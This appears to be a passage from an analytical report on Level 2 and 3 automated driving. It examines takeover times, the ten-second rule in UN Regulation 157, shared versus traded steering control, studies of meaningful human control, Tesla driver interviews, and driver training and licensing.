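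We learn less about sleep from these figures. Closing one's eyes for an experiment is different from sleeping for half an hour. Zhang and colleagues thought drowsiness was likely to matter, but they left it out of their wider analysis because many papers did not record it. They left out the length of the automated drive for the same reason.

Carmakers should worry about the effect of practice. Drivers responded one second faster the second time, and many experiments test the same person repeatedly. An owner may get her first urgent request after months without one, and unlike a participant in a takeover study, she has no particular reason to expect it that day. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

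Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time. In an earlier review of 25 studies, which Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with a budget of three seconds took 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with seven seconds took 3.04. They seem to have adjusted to the time available, so takeover time partly measures how hurried they are. Zhang and colleagues want researchers to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do it. Until they do, it is a mistake to read 2.72 seconds as the time people need.

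Gold, Happee and Bengler (2018), in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, fitted a model to 753 takeovers in simulators and checked it against 729 others, mostly from unrelated researchers. The model accurately predicted both takeover time and the probability of a crash. The time budget, traffic density and practice had the strongest influence, while the driver's age and previous task explained little. However, all the takeovers used to build the model began with two crashed vehicles blocking the lane, so it may not apply to takeovers caused by a faded line or a confusing set of cones.

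Studies disagree on the direction of some effects. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates each increase in traffic with takeover times about 11 percent shorter, whereas traffic made drivers half a second slower in Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. Both could be true if busy roads make some drivers hurry and give others more to work out. In that case, a quick first input in dense traffic would not show that the driver had understood the situation.

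### The slowest drivers

Most of these experiments tested urgent takeovers, but many handovers will be routine, such as at the end of a motorway. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long people take when there is no urgency. They put 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), with and without a second task. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Their times were longer and varied more when they had a second task.

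At that speed a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The slowest driver might have taken over much faster with a reason to rush, so we cannot tell from his result how much time he needed. Still, it shows how badly a designer can misjudge a routine handover by looking at the average. Eriksson and Stanton complained that researchers had drifted into designing for mean and median values alone.

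The shape of the distribution of takeover times matters as much as the average. In an invented example, drivers' takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 2 seconds. If the times followed a symmetrical bell curve, about one driver in 4,300 would need more than ten seconds. But response times have a long tail on the slow side, and on a skewed (log-normal) curve with the same mean and spread, about one driver in 90 would need more than ten seconds. Over a million requests, that is roughly 11,000 drivers instead of 230.

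Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the spread of takeover times, so whatever slows the average driver, such as holding a phone, tends to delay the slowest drivers even more. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, pointed out that individuals could have taken much longer than the averages in the meta-analysis and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

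Drivers of similar age can differ in how quickly they respond to a takeover request. In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) tested 32 drivers aged 22 to 34 and had them watch the road throughout. When the car ahead braked hard at the moment of the request, the drivers took between 0 and 3.3 seconds to brake.

Whoever sets a time budget therefore decides how many drivers will fail to take over in time. If the budget suits the median driver, about half of drivers will need longer. The maker can know this in advance without knowing which drivers they will be, and it is hard to blame those drivers for slowness the maker expected.

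### Fast reactions and bad driving

Morales-Alvarez, Certad and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Driving Systems*, had 23 people ride in a simulated Level 3 car at 80 km/h. Boxes fell onto the road 100 metres ahead, 4.5 seconds away, and the car issued a takeover request at the same moment. On average, drivers began to steer after 0.9 to 1.4 seconds, depending on what they had been doing. Yet without steering assistance, 15 of the 23 hit the boxes after sitting idle, and 20 did after doing a visual test on a phone. Drivers who had been typing began to steer 0.3 seconds later than idle drivers, but the same number crashed.

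The crash rate deserves little weight. The researchers told the participants to change lanes and come back, though a driver who braked after 1.4 seconds could have stopped in the remaining 70 metres without braking very hard. None of the participants had driven with such automation before, and all of them were sitting in front of monitors. But the experiment does show that a quick reaction doesn't ensure good driving, since the drivers reacted quickly and most then drove badly.

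Zhou and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a transition by how safe it is from start to finish rather than by reaction time. One of their drivers reacted 0.8 seconds sooner with a system that shared the driving than without it, but came closer to a collision because he braked inefficiently.

In a review of 11 studies cited by Zhang and colleagues, drivers with longer time budgets took over more slowly but better. The reviewers considered anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. Another review, of 17 studies, considered ten seconds adequate, though the driver's state and the situation could change this. Level 2 recordings collected by Wang and Zhou also suggest that danger often continues after the driver's first input.

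The driver in the earlier example, who had four seconds and swerved into a member of the road crew, reacted roughly as one would expect from these experiments.

### Ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets the conditions for approving Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It came into force in January 2021, and the treaty record (United Nations, 2020) lists 57 parties to it. A driver may activate such a system only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a car that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer place to stop.

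The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. If the car knows of an event in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver does nothing. If the event is unplanned, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation's examples of unplanned events include road construction and missing lane markings. A failure in the system also requires an immediate demand.

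The rest follows a timetable:

- At the start, the car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. If the driver was watching a film on the car's own screen, the film stops. The car keeps driving and may slow down.
- Within 4 seconds, the car must escalate the warning and include something the driver can feel, unless it is standing still.
- After 10 seconds at the earliest, if the driver has not taken over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lamps and slows down, normally by no more than 4 metres per second every second. After a severe failure it may begin at once.
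- The manoeuvre ends with the car stationary, in the least risky place it can reach under the circumstances. The system then switches off, and the driver cannot use it again until she has restarted the engine.

The driver can take over at any time by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. During a takeover request, she can also take over just by taking hold of the wheel, provided the car can confirm that she is attentive, for instance because she is looking at the road or the mirrors. Stopping the film does not stop her from using a phone in her hand, which slowed drivers by more than a second in the experiments.

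The distances are long at motorway speed:

| Speed | Distance in 4 s | Distance in 10 s | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | Total from the demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 67 m | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m |
| 110 km/h | 122 m | 306 m | 117 m | about 420 m |
| 130 km/h | 144 m | 361 m | 163 m | about 520 m |

The totals assume that the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes steadily. With a map, the car can easily issue a takeover request half a kilometre before an exit. If a crew put out cones overnight, the car would have to recognise them from half a kilometre away or start slowing sooner.

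The ten seconds are the time the car must normally wait before it stops relying on the driver to take over, not a guaranteed warning time. The regulation requires only that the takeover demand leave sufficient time for a safe transition, and an unplanned event may be much closer than ten seconds away. If the cones come into view five seconds ahead, the driver gets at most five seconds' warning, and the car must meanwhile keep driving and brake if the lane is blocked.

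The ten seconds also do not have to be enough for every driver. At 130 km/h the car needs another nine seconds to stop, so a slow driver has about 19 seconds to take over. The car would have stopped before the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's participants took over. For such drivers, the regulation has the car stop automatically instead of waiting longer, which is sensible if the car can stop safely.

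### Is there someone who can respond?

All this assumes that the driver can respond, and Regulation 157 requires the car to check that she can. The car must issue a transition demand if she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt. It must also monitor at least two signs that she is available, such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. If any monitored sign has not shown her to be available within the last 30 seconds, the car must warn her at once, and it must issue a transition demand if the warning lasts 15 seconds.

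A driver who falls asleep may go 45 seconds before the car asks her to take over, and the car normally waits at least ten more seconds before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h it covers about 1.6 kilometres in those 45 seconds. If there are traffic cones on that stretch, the car will be asking a sleeping driver to take over. A driver absorbed in her phone blinks and moves, so she passes the car's check that she is awake, as she should at Level 3, but the check doesn't measure how quickly she could make sense of the road.

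China's mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, will require something similar from July 2027. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, a Level 3 car must monitor the user's ability to take over, and the system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (Lin, 2026) reports that the standard also specifies when and how a car must carry out a minimal-risk strategy.

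The monitoring duty is partly based on the recommended standard of 2024. IGARR's *China* (2026) outlined the new text in March. One appendix sets out the technical requirements for monitoring and revises a clause from the 2024 standard, and another adds requirements for Level 3 on expressways. The main change is that manufacturers will have to comply before they can sell the cars.

Being able to take over requires more than being available. A camera can detect that the driver is awake, upright and facing forward, but her ability also depends on the traffic, whether she has taken over before and what is in her hands. The car can observe only some of these. If it recognises a phone in her hand, for example, it could ask her to take over earlier when approaching a planned exit, where it has time to spare.

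### Foreseeing one's own failure

Regulation 157 requires an activated system to recognise every situation in which it has to return control to the driver. This is demanding because, to warn the driver ten seconds ahead, the car must predict that it will be unable to cope. That is simple when the limit is on a map. If a sensor breaks, the car may detect the fault at once, but only after it has happened. If the software misreads a scene, the car may not detect the error at all, because the same software often has to both interpret the scene and detect mistakes in that interpretation.

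This produces a dilemma for Level 3. If the car can detect a problem ten seconds ahead, it usually has enough distance to slow down and stop, so it hardly needs a driver to stay safe. If it cannot, the driver gets little or no warning. The driver's help matters most when the car detects a problem late and cannot resolve it alone, but that is also when the experiments give the least reason to rely on the driver. Some people conclude that manufacturers should skip Level 3.

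Engineers can reply that the car does not depend on the driver. The regulation requires it to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it may operate. To do so, the car only has to detect that something solid is in the way, not understand what the cones mean. In the case with four seconds' warning, the car was 122 metres from the cones at 110 km/h. It could have stopped before reaching them by braking at once at about 3.8 metres per second squared, and the regulation counts braking as an emergency only above 5. A car that met the regulation and recognised the cones as an obstacle should already have been slowing down when the driver reached for the wheel.

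This reply is strong for hazards that the car has detected, but weaker on where the car stops. Under the regulation, the car must make the least risky stop it can. If there is no gap in the traffic or no shoulder, that may mean stopping in its own lane on a motorway, with other vehicles approaching from behind at full speed. The car must normally wait until three seconds into the manoeuvre before it starts to change lanes. After a severe failure, it may no longer be able to meet the regulation's requirements, and then it need only aim to make a safe transfer to the driver possible.

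The reply does not cover silent failures, which trigger neither the takeover request nor the automatic stop. A separate emergency braking system may still react to the cones, and manufacturers can reduce such errors by comparing readings from independent sensors.

A driver can also make things worse by doing what the car has asked. If she looks up and takes hold of the wheel, the car may treat this as a takeover and switch its automation off, even though it was braking correctly and she has only begun to understand the cones ahead. The regulation allows the car to delay the switch while it is braking to avoid an imminent collision, and to weaken or ignore a movement of the wheel or pedals that would cause one. Otherwise, control passes to her at once. The car must not switch to Level 2 assistance at that moment, but it may keep correcting her steering for a while and withdraw this support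 gradually so that she can get used to steering.

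## Shared control as an alternative to handover

A handover requires someone who is not steering to start steering, often within seconds. Some engineers would avoid this by keeping the driver steering throughout. She keeps her hands on the wheel while a motor turns the same wheel for the automation, and the car follows their combined force. Engineers call this *haptic* (touch-based) *shared control*. In *traded control*, which includes all the handovers described so far, the car and the driver take turns steering.

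The distinction between shared and traded control dates from 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank wrote that a human and a computer share control if they work on the same task at the same time, and trade it if they do so at different times. Usage still varies, and *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) counts switching between driver and automation as a kind of shared control. Sheridan and Verplank's narrower meaning is more useful here.

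### How the two kinds of steering work

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, built simple versions of shared and traded control for a driving simulator at Delft. In their traded control, the automation steers until the driver applies a torque of more than 0.2 newton metres to the wheel, roughly the torque of a 100-gram weight hanging from the side of the rim. The automation's force then drops to zero and the driver steers alone. Once the driver's torque has stayed below the threshold for more than a second, the automation gradually increases its force until it has full authority again.

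In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation apply torque to the steering wheel at the same time, so control does not switch from one to the other. The driver feels the automation's pull in her hands and can let the wheel turn or hold it against the pull, which continues while she resists.

In the roadworks example, a Level 2 car with traded control steers towards the cones, and the driver has to see this and steer away. If she then relaxes for a second, the automation resumes control and may head for the cones again. With shared control she may feel the mistake before she sees it, but she has to keep her hands on the wheel for the whole journey.

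A car can share the steering with the driver while adaptive cruise control handles the speed. It can also mix the driver's and the automation's commands in software, as Zhou and colleagues did by giving each half the control. In that design, the driver notices the automation's half only from how the car moves.

### The case for sharing

The Delft engineer David Abbink has argued for shared control in a classroom debate that he and two colleagues held for about ten years. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents the debate, with de Winter arguing for traded control and Petermeijer looking for a compromise. Abbink thinks traded control causes most of the problems with supervision. In his view, a driver who steers all the time should keep her skills, know whether the automation is on, and learn by feel where it goes wrong. He limits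 the claim to cars whose drivers remain responsible when the automation fails. If manufacturers accepted that responsibility, he would prefer traded control.

His most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, in which a sensor failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers with haptic shared control stayed in their lane, while all those with ordinary automation left the road. De Winter replies that a complete failure at the worst possible moment is very rare.

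Shared control can also change the effect of a failure. *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022) describes a simulation in which a camera stops detecting the car ahead. With full automation, the accelerator goes down by itself. The haptic pedal, which pushes back against the driver's foot, just becomes easier to press, so the car speeds up only if the driver lets it.

Some researchers use shared control to help drivers through a handover rather than replace it. In the experiment with boxes falling onto the road, from *Automated Driving Systems*, drivers also tried a steering wheel that nudged them around the boxes after the takeover request. With the nudges, collisions fell from 20 to 6 when drivers had been doing a visual test, and from 15 to 4 when they had been typing. Their reactions were significantly faster only after the visual test, so the nudges mainly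 helped them steer. However, the software needed a path around the boxes, and a car that has such a path could often drive it alone.

The half-and-half takeover that Zhou and colleagues tested gave less consistent results. Drivers kept a larger safety margin on average, but they generally braked later, and several of them crashed when the car ahead braked hard at the moment of the takeover request.

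### Twenty-four drivers and a motorcyclist

George and colleagues, including Abbink, studied whether drivers experience meaningful human control and whether their behaviour shows it. They recruited 24 people aged 23 to 36 at Delft University of Technology, who wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car travelled along a two-way rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, and participants could only steer. To pass slower traffic, they repeatedly had to move into the opposite lane and return before oncoming vehicles reached them.

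Each participant drove one trial by hand, then four with shared control and four with traded control in random order. Each trial lasted about 100 seconds. In every automated trial the system failed once without warning, following a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. The researchers had told participants that the automation might misdetect objects and that they would have to step in.

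After each automated trial, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five were based on three of the four design properties that Delft researchers proposed in 2021. They covered whether the driver had enough control, whether the car understood her intentions, whether she understood its behaviour, whether the two worked towards the same goal, and whether she felt responsible. The other two statements concerned safety and trust. George and colleagues left out the first property, the moral operational design domain, because it was the same in both modes.

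They made eight predictions about how shared control would change driving, and four held.

| Measure | Prediction for shared control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | Shorter |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | Longer |
| Highest torque the driver applied | Lower | Lower |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | Higher |
| Conflict between the driver's and the car's torque | Lower | No clear difference |
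| Rate of steering reversals | Lower | No clear difference |
| Jerkiness of the car's movement | Lower | No clear difference |
| Deviation from the automation's path | Higher | No clear difference |

The difference in reaction time was large, at 1.33 standard deviations, but George and colleagues detected reactions differently in the two modes. A reaction began when the driver took authority from the automation under traded control, and when her torque first opposed the automation's under shared control. They also counted takeovers differently. Several quick corrections under traded control could count as one takeover, because the automation stayed out until the driver had relaxed for a second, whereas each new push against the automation under shared control counted separately.

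Time to collision, the time left before two vehicles would hit each other if both kept the same speed and direction, does not depend on these definitions. It was also better with shared control, but only by about a third of a standard deviation. So shared control probably helped drivers avoid the motorcyclist, but by less than the reaction times suggest.

George and colleagues also made fifteen predictions linking behaviour to the ratings. Only one held: drivers felt less understood by the car the more their torque and the car's opposed each other. Another link was statistically significant but ran opposite to the prediction, and the other thirteen were not significant. With fifteen tests at the usual 5 percent level, chance alone would produce at least one significant result more than half the time. After a correction for this, the link between opposing torques and feeling understood remains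 significant, but the reversed link does not.

### Feeling in control and being in control

Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to give higher ratings for control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected.

Complacency could explain this, since a driver who feels in control may watch less closely. George and colleagues doubt it because shared control had both the higher ratings for control and the faster reactions. But their statistical model compares ratings while holding the mode constant, so drivers could still be complacent within each mode. They suggest instead that a driver who reacts late has to make a large correction, which feels like taking charge, while one who reacts early makes a small correction and hardly notices it. If so, coming closer to hitting the motorcyclist may lead a driver to report more control.

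The finding that drivers felt understood is awkward for a different reason, because the controller only followed a path recorded in advance, with settings that never adapted to the driver. In every automated trial, that path led into a motorcyclist's way. Drivers felt understood when the wheel did not resist their steering. George and colleagues conclude that designers may be able to create this feeling by tuning the steering carefully, without making the car more intelligent.

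The rating still has some value, because a wheel that gives way easily responds to the driver's most immediate reasons, her intentions to steer left or right. But the design property behind the question requires the person and the machine to have compatible representations of the task, and a high score is not evidence that they do. A manufacturer could raise its scores by making the wheel give way more easily, without making the software any better at detecting motorcyclists.

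George and colleagues accept that feeling in control does not establish that the conditions for meaningful human control are met. Asking drivers helps more with some conditions than others. Tracking concerns what the car does, so a driver's impression is indirect evidence at best. Tracing includes drivers' awareness of their own responsibility, which an interviewer can reasonably ask about, but it also requires a correct understanding of the car, and drivers can be confident in a mistaken one. Drivers who understand the car should be able to predict what it will do next. The Delft ratings do not test this ability, but Verhagen and colleagues' method of pausing the simulation to question the operator would.

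Low ratings are therefore more informative than high ones. A driver who says she has no idea what the car will do probably lacks the understanding that tracing requires, whereas a driver's claim to understand the car still needs to be checked.

Participants rated their responsibility fairly high in both modes, with no significant difference. The researchers had told them that intervening was their job, and this seems to have been enough for them to accept responsibility, whether or not the system left them able to intervene. A driver's sincere statement that she felt responsible is therefore poor evidence that it would be fair to blame her.

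### What the experiment leaves open

George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method of evaluation. All the participants were young, and most were students or academics with little experience of automated cars. The speed was fixed, so participants could not brake, which many drivers would do first. Neither mode gave warnings or takeover requests. Better versions of traded control would include them, so the comparison may favor shared control.

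The timing of the failures is the test's main limitation as evidence about supervision. Participants met eight failures in about 14 minutes and knew that failures were possible, so the test cannot show whether holding an active wheel keeps a driver alert for an hour in which almost nothing goes wrong.

After the last trial, participants also described in writing what raised or lowered their sense of control. They disliked forces that opposed their intentions and having to readjust after abrupt takeovers, and they liked being able to override the automation easily. Two researchers coded these answers and at first agreed on 38 of 57 factors. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was −0.20, worse than chance. Kappa can mislead when, as here, the coders never agree that a factor is absent. An alternative measure gave a moderate 0.54. The coders settled their disagreements by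 discussion, so the comments are better treated as explanations to test than as findings.

### Hands on the wheel, mind elsewhere

Field evidence gives some reason to doubt that sharing the steering keeps a driver attentive. Volvo's Pilot Assist, which De Winter counts as haptic shared control, requires hands on the wheel. Yet drivers in the four-week trial were distracted more often when it was on, and IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that this was true whether they used it a lot or hardly at all. Petermeijer warns that a driver may be physically engaged without paying attention.

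Surveys are more encouraging. For *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) questioned owners of cars with Level 2 systems. At the time, Ford's and Nissan's systems stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, and Tesla's and General Motors' did not. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of systems that stayed on were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in risky situations. But these are stated intentions, and people who want to steer may choose cars that let them. Most owners believed their car let them steer without switching the system off, whether or not it did.

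### Comfort, emergencies and blame

Drivers buy automation largely for comfort, and shared control takes some of it away. Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer* reports that IIHS's president has called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". Drivers who have to hold the wheel and feel it tug may switch the system off and lose whatever benefit it had. De Winter adds that the benefits are small. In one simulator study, drivers with shared steering kept 1.3 centimetres closer to the centre of a narrow lane on average, but they also drove faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106.

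Abbink replies that a Level 2 driver is not supposed to do anything else anyway, so she mostly gives up comfort she should not have had. This is a good answer at Level 2, but at Level 3 the driver may read or watch a film, which she cannot do if the system needs her hands on the wheel. Shared control is therefore an alternative to supervising an automated car. It does not replace the Level 3 handover, though it may make it gentler. Drivers also do not always find shared control less comfortable. On a test track, Petermeijer and colleagues had the same software steer a car too close to a parked one, with and without shared control. Drivers preferred correcting the software through a shared wheel to switching it off.

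Shared control is harder to defend in emergencies. De Winter takes a simulator study in which the automation steered around a pedestrian, and assumes that it does the right thing in 99 percent of cases and steers into oncoming traffic in the rest. In 1,000 emergencies, there would then be 10 collisions if the automation steers alone, 55 if it shares the wheel and pulls strongly, and 228 if it pulls weakly, because drivers resist the swerve. Abbink would leave such emergency systems out of the debate, since they act only at the last moment and do something drivers cannot. De Winter calls this moving the goalposts, but the two positions are compatible, because a car can share the steering in ordinary driving and take over for the half-second in which no human could react.

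For ordinary driving, Petermeijer proposes a compromise between traded and shared control. The car and driver would trade control where the road is simple and the car can give long notice and bring itself to safety. They would share control where the system's limits are hard to predict. He thinks drivers may have to steer manually in dense city traffic, without either form of automation. He admits that the curves he draws to support this are hypothetical.

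Shared control may also make it less clear who is responsible. After a crash under traded control, the car's log can show whether the driver or the automation was steering. Under shared control, both were steering, and a manufacturer can point out that the driver's hands were on the wheel. One Delft participant felt less responsible when the shared wheel forced them into a manoeuvre.

Defenders of shared control can reply that the clear log was never much help at Level 2, where the driver is expected to be responsible for the automation's steering as well as her own. A shared wheel can also record both torques, as the Delft simulator did, so an investigator could see that the automation pulled towards the cones and the driver pulled away. The investigator could not tell from this record whether she could have pulled harder, though a driver who resisted and lost has a better excuse than one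 who never touched the wheel. In de Winter's figures, a strong pull prevents more collisions when the automation is right, but it is also harder to resist when the automation is wrong. The engineer who sets the strength of the motor therefore decides how far the driver can correct the car.

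## Driver knowledge, training and licensing

A driver who has to correct an automated car, by pulling against a shared wheel or taking over, needs the knowledge and skill that tracing requires. She has to know the car's limits, which mode it is in and what it will do next. She also has to know how fast she can react, because her reaction speed determines how early she must act.

People learn little about their own limits from ordinary driving. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues report in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* that, in a study on real roads, drivers' visual attention could take at least 15 seconds to return to its normal manual-driving level after automation. A driver who has her hands on the wheel after two seconds may well think she has already recovered.

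### Interviews with Tesla drivers

*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) examines whether drivers of real cars meet the conditions of meaningful human control. It analyses 99 of the interviews that Nordhoff had previously held with 103 Tesla users, leaving out four held in German. The participants drove with Autopilot or with Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a test version of a Level 2 system that also makes turns and changes lanes off the motorway. The theory was not mentioned to them in the interviews.

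The analysis of tracking covered only drivers' and the manufacturer's expectations of safety, and only four features: emergency braking, collision warnings, lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring. The two standards were whether each feature had behaved as Tesla describes it and whether the driver trusted it or felt safe with it. Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring met both standards in more than 80 percent of the relevant passages. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. One driver said the car had braked for a vehicle the driver had not seen. Another had to take over to avoid a piece of wood on the road, and others complained that the car braked for nothing.

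Feeling safe is weak evidence that the car responds to the driver's reasons. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same interviews, reports seven passages in which the car did not brake as the driver wanted but the driver still felt safe. One of these drivers kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. In such cases the driver felt safe partly because they were ready to intervene.

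The researchers took their criteria for tracing from Tesla's instructions to drivers. The table shows how many participants mentioned each theme, and one person could mention several.

| Instruction | What it was meant to show | Themes and number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both hands on the wheel | Knowledge | Both hands 39, one hand 13, depends on the system 16 |
| Stay alert | Knowledge | Watching the surroundings 17, varies on motorways 7, depends on the system 26 |
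| Be ready to correct the car | Ability | Ready at the wheel 19, ready at the pedals 10, depends on the system 28 |
| Keep responsibility | Moral awareness | Agrees 19 |

Participants generally knew that they had to supervise the car and accepted responsibility for it, but many did not follow the instructions. They tended to relax with Autopilot, especially on familiar or empty motorways, and to stay alert with FSD Beta, which they trusted less. Some rested one hand on the wheel just heavily enough to register on the sensor. Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system fully meets the conditions of meaningful human control.

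Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion about tracing. They counted keeping hands on the wheel and staying alert as knowledge, but these are behaviours, and a driver could do both without knowing that the car misreads roadworks. They also looked for a responsible person only among drivers, because Tesla assigns responsibility to them, but the theory would also accept a suitable designer. They kept only themes that at least five people mentioned, so the results may omit a few drivers who rejected responsibility.

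One interview shows how tracking can be good while tracing is poor. A participant with no sight on the right side was grateful for blind-spot monitoring and said that getting through Atlanta's busy motorway would be impossible without Autopilot. The researchers counted this as a success because the lane keeping worked as intended and the driver trusted it. But the driver doubted being able to drive that road unaided, and would have had to do so if Autopilot failed.

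The researchers recruited participants through Tesla groups on social media and through referrals, and Tesla had chosen the FSD Beta users partly for their safety scores. These people probably knew more about their cars than the average owner, so the interviews cannot show how many drivers understand their cars or how often drivers look away. The participants' admissions of inattention are more useful, because an enthusiast speaking on video to a researcher has little reason to invent a lapse. If well-informed drivers relax despite knowing the rules, ignorance cannot fully explain why drivers stop paying attention.

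### What the driving examiners thought

*A practitioner's view of driver training for automated driving from driving examiners* (Heikoop, Calvert and colleagues, 2020) reports a two-hour discussion with eleven Dutch driving examiners in September 2018. The Delft team chose examiners because they see every day what new drivers find hard, and recruited them through CBR, the Dutch body that tests drivers.

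The examiners agreed that drivers often do not understand the assistance functions in their cars. Some drivers, for example, brake at the first beep of a parking sensor. The examiners did not blame drivers, because nobody had taught them about these functions when they bought the car. The examiners could not identify anyone responsible for teaching drivers, and said it was not their own job because they do not train novices.

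They also considered it a serious safety problem that cars surprise their drivers. They gave the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows behind other traffic. A driver leaves a busy motorway, forgetting that the cruise control is on, and the car accelerates on the exit because there is no longer slow traffic ahead. To prevent this, the driver has to remember which mode the car is in and know what it does when the road clears, and a single lesson could plausibly teach both.

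The examiners were much less hopeful about supervision. They supervise candidates for a living and described this as very demanding work that requires extensive training. They did not think it feasible to train everyone for it, and urged designers not to make drivers monitor automation. Their experience is relevant, but a good Level 2 system makes mistakes much less often than a nervous candidate, so it may be harder to stay alert while monitoring the system.

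The examiners' recommendation to abolish Levels 3 and 4 was less sound, because it assumed that these levels require more monitoring than Level 2, when they require less. If experienced examiners can misunderstand the division of roles between driver and system, ordinary buyers can too.

Participants in the discussion disagreed about training. Some thought drivers could learn only from experience, because the software's decisions are opaque, while others wanted drivers to have lessons before they got into trouble. The discussion is limited evidence for either view, because Heikoop and colleagues worked from minutes and the lead researcher's memory, and they say the conclusions are their own.

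### What practice improves

Experiments suggest that practice helps with some tasks. Heikoop and colleagues cite a study by Larsson, Kircher and Hultgren, in which drivers who were used to adaptive cruise control responded faster to a potentially dangerous situation than drivers who were not. There was no such advantage when the car also steered or only steered. They also cite Payre, Cestac and Delhomme, who found that suitable training could reduce excessive trust in a fully automated car. On-road studies cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues found that drivers took over faster after several rides. This fits the meta-analysis of 129 studies, in which drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first.

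Experience can also make drivers worse supervisors. In another on-road study that Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite, new users of Level 2 systems reported doing more unrelated things over time and became more comfortable not watching the automation closely. The Volvo drivers in the IIHS trial changed in the same direction within a month. A practised driver may therefore respond faster to a takeover request but be less likely to notice an error that comes without one. An experiment that measures only takeover time would detect the first effect and miss the second.

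Training therefore has to be judged by the task it prepares drivers for. A course that teaches people to respond quickly when a car asks them to take over is useful at Level 3, but completing it is no evidence that they will supervise a Level 2 system better.

### Assessors in a car that seemed to drive itself

Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied what a licence test for Level 3 should check. In November 2024 they put professional assessors from CBR, who train its examiners, into a modified Renault Espace. Each assessor sat in the back with a dummy steering wheel and a screen that showed the road ahead. A partition hid a professional driver, who drove the car through real traffic jams as an automated system would. Assessors could switch the "automation" on below 60 km/h and were free to look away until a takeover request came. They had to think aloud.

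In the study, eight assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests to take over, and took over another 43 times without being asked. On each takeover they checked the mirrors and looked for the reason for the request, and were confused when they could not find one. They often took over because the car was leaving long gaps that would irritate other drivers. Most kept watching the road although they did not have to. One attributed this to a professional habit, and another acknowledged that ordinary drivers would probably check the mirrors less often.

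From this the researchers propose that a test should check four things:

- whether the candidate looks all around the car after a takeover request, before steering or braking
- whether she looks for the reason for the request
- whether she takes over unasked when the car disrupts traffic
- whether she confirms which mode the car is in after each change

These are sensible and easy for an examiner to observe. But a Dutch driving test lasts only about 30 minutes, and the researchers accept that it cannot show whether a candidate will stay attentive during a long automated drive.

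The assessors stayed attentive for 73 minutes on average, but this is weak evidence that professional training solves the problem, because the conditions were unusually favourable. Control changed hands about once every four and a half minutes, the assessors were talking throughout, and a researcher sat beside them. None of this applies to a commuter whose car has driven without incident for months.

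The experiment also provides incomplete evidence about Level 3, because most of the assessors already knew what was around them. An ordinary user who has been reading email must make sense of the traffic from scratch. To test the skill that Level 3 requires, an examiner would have to make the candidate look away before triggering a takeover request.

Another weakness of the analysis is that a large language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, identified the themes in the transcripts and chose the quotations. The researchers had to remove one quotation because it came from the experimenter. Other models produced similar themes, which makes it less likely that one model invented them. The researchers recommend comparing the themes with ones that experienced human analysts develop independently.

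### Licence tests at the end of 2026

In the Netherlands, the licence test largely determines what instructors teach, so changing the test can change the lessons. According to the Dutch technology magazine Computable, CBR has allowed driver-assistance systems in its tests since January 2016, when candidates could choose whether to use them. In January 2023, CBR added guidelines on using the systems safely to its procedure for the practical car test, but there was no standard method of assessing how candidates used them. Kharkwal (2023) tried to develop one in *Introducing ADAS Evaluation into a Driving Exam*, a Delft master's thesis written with CBR.

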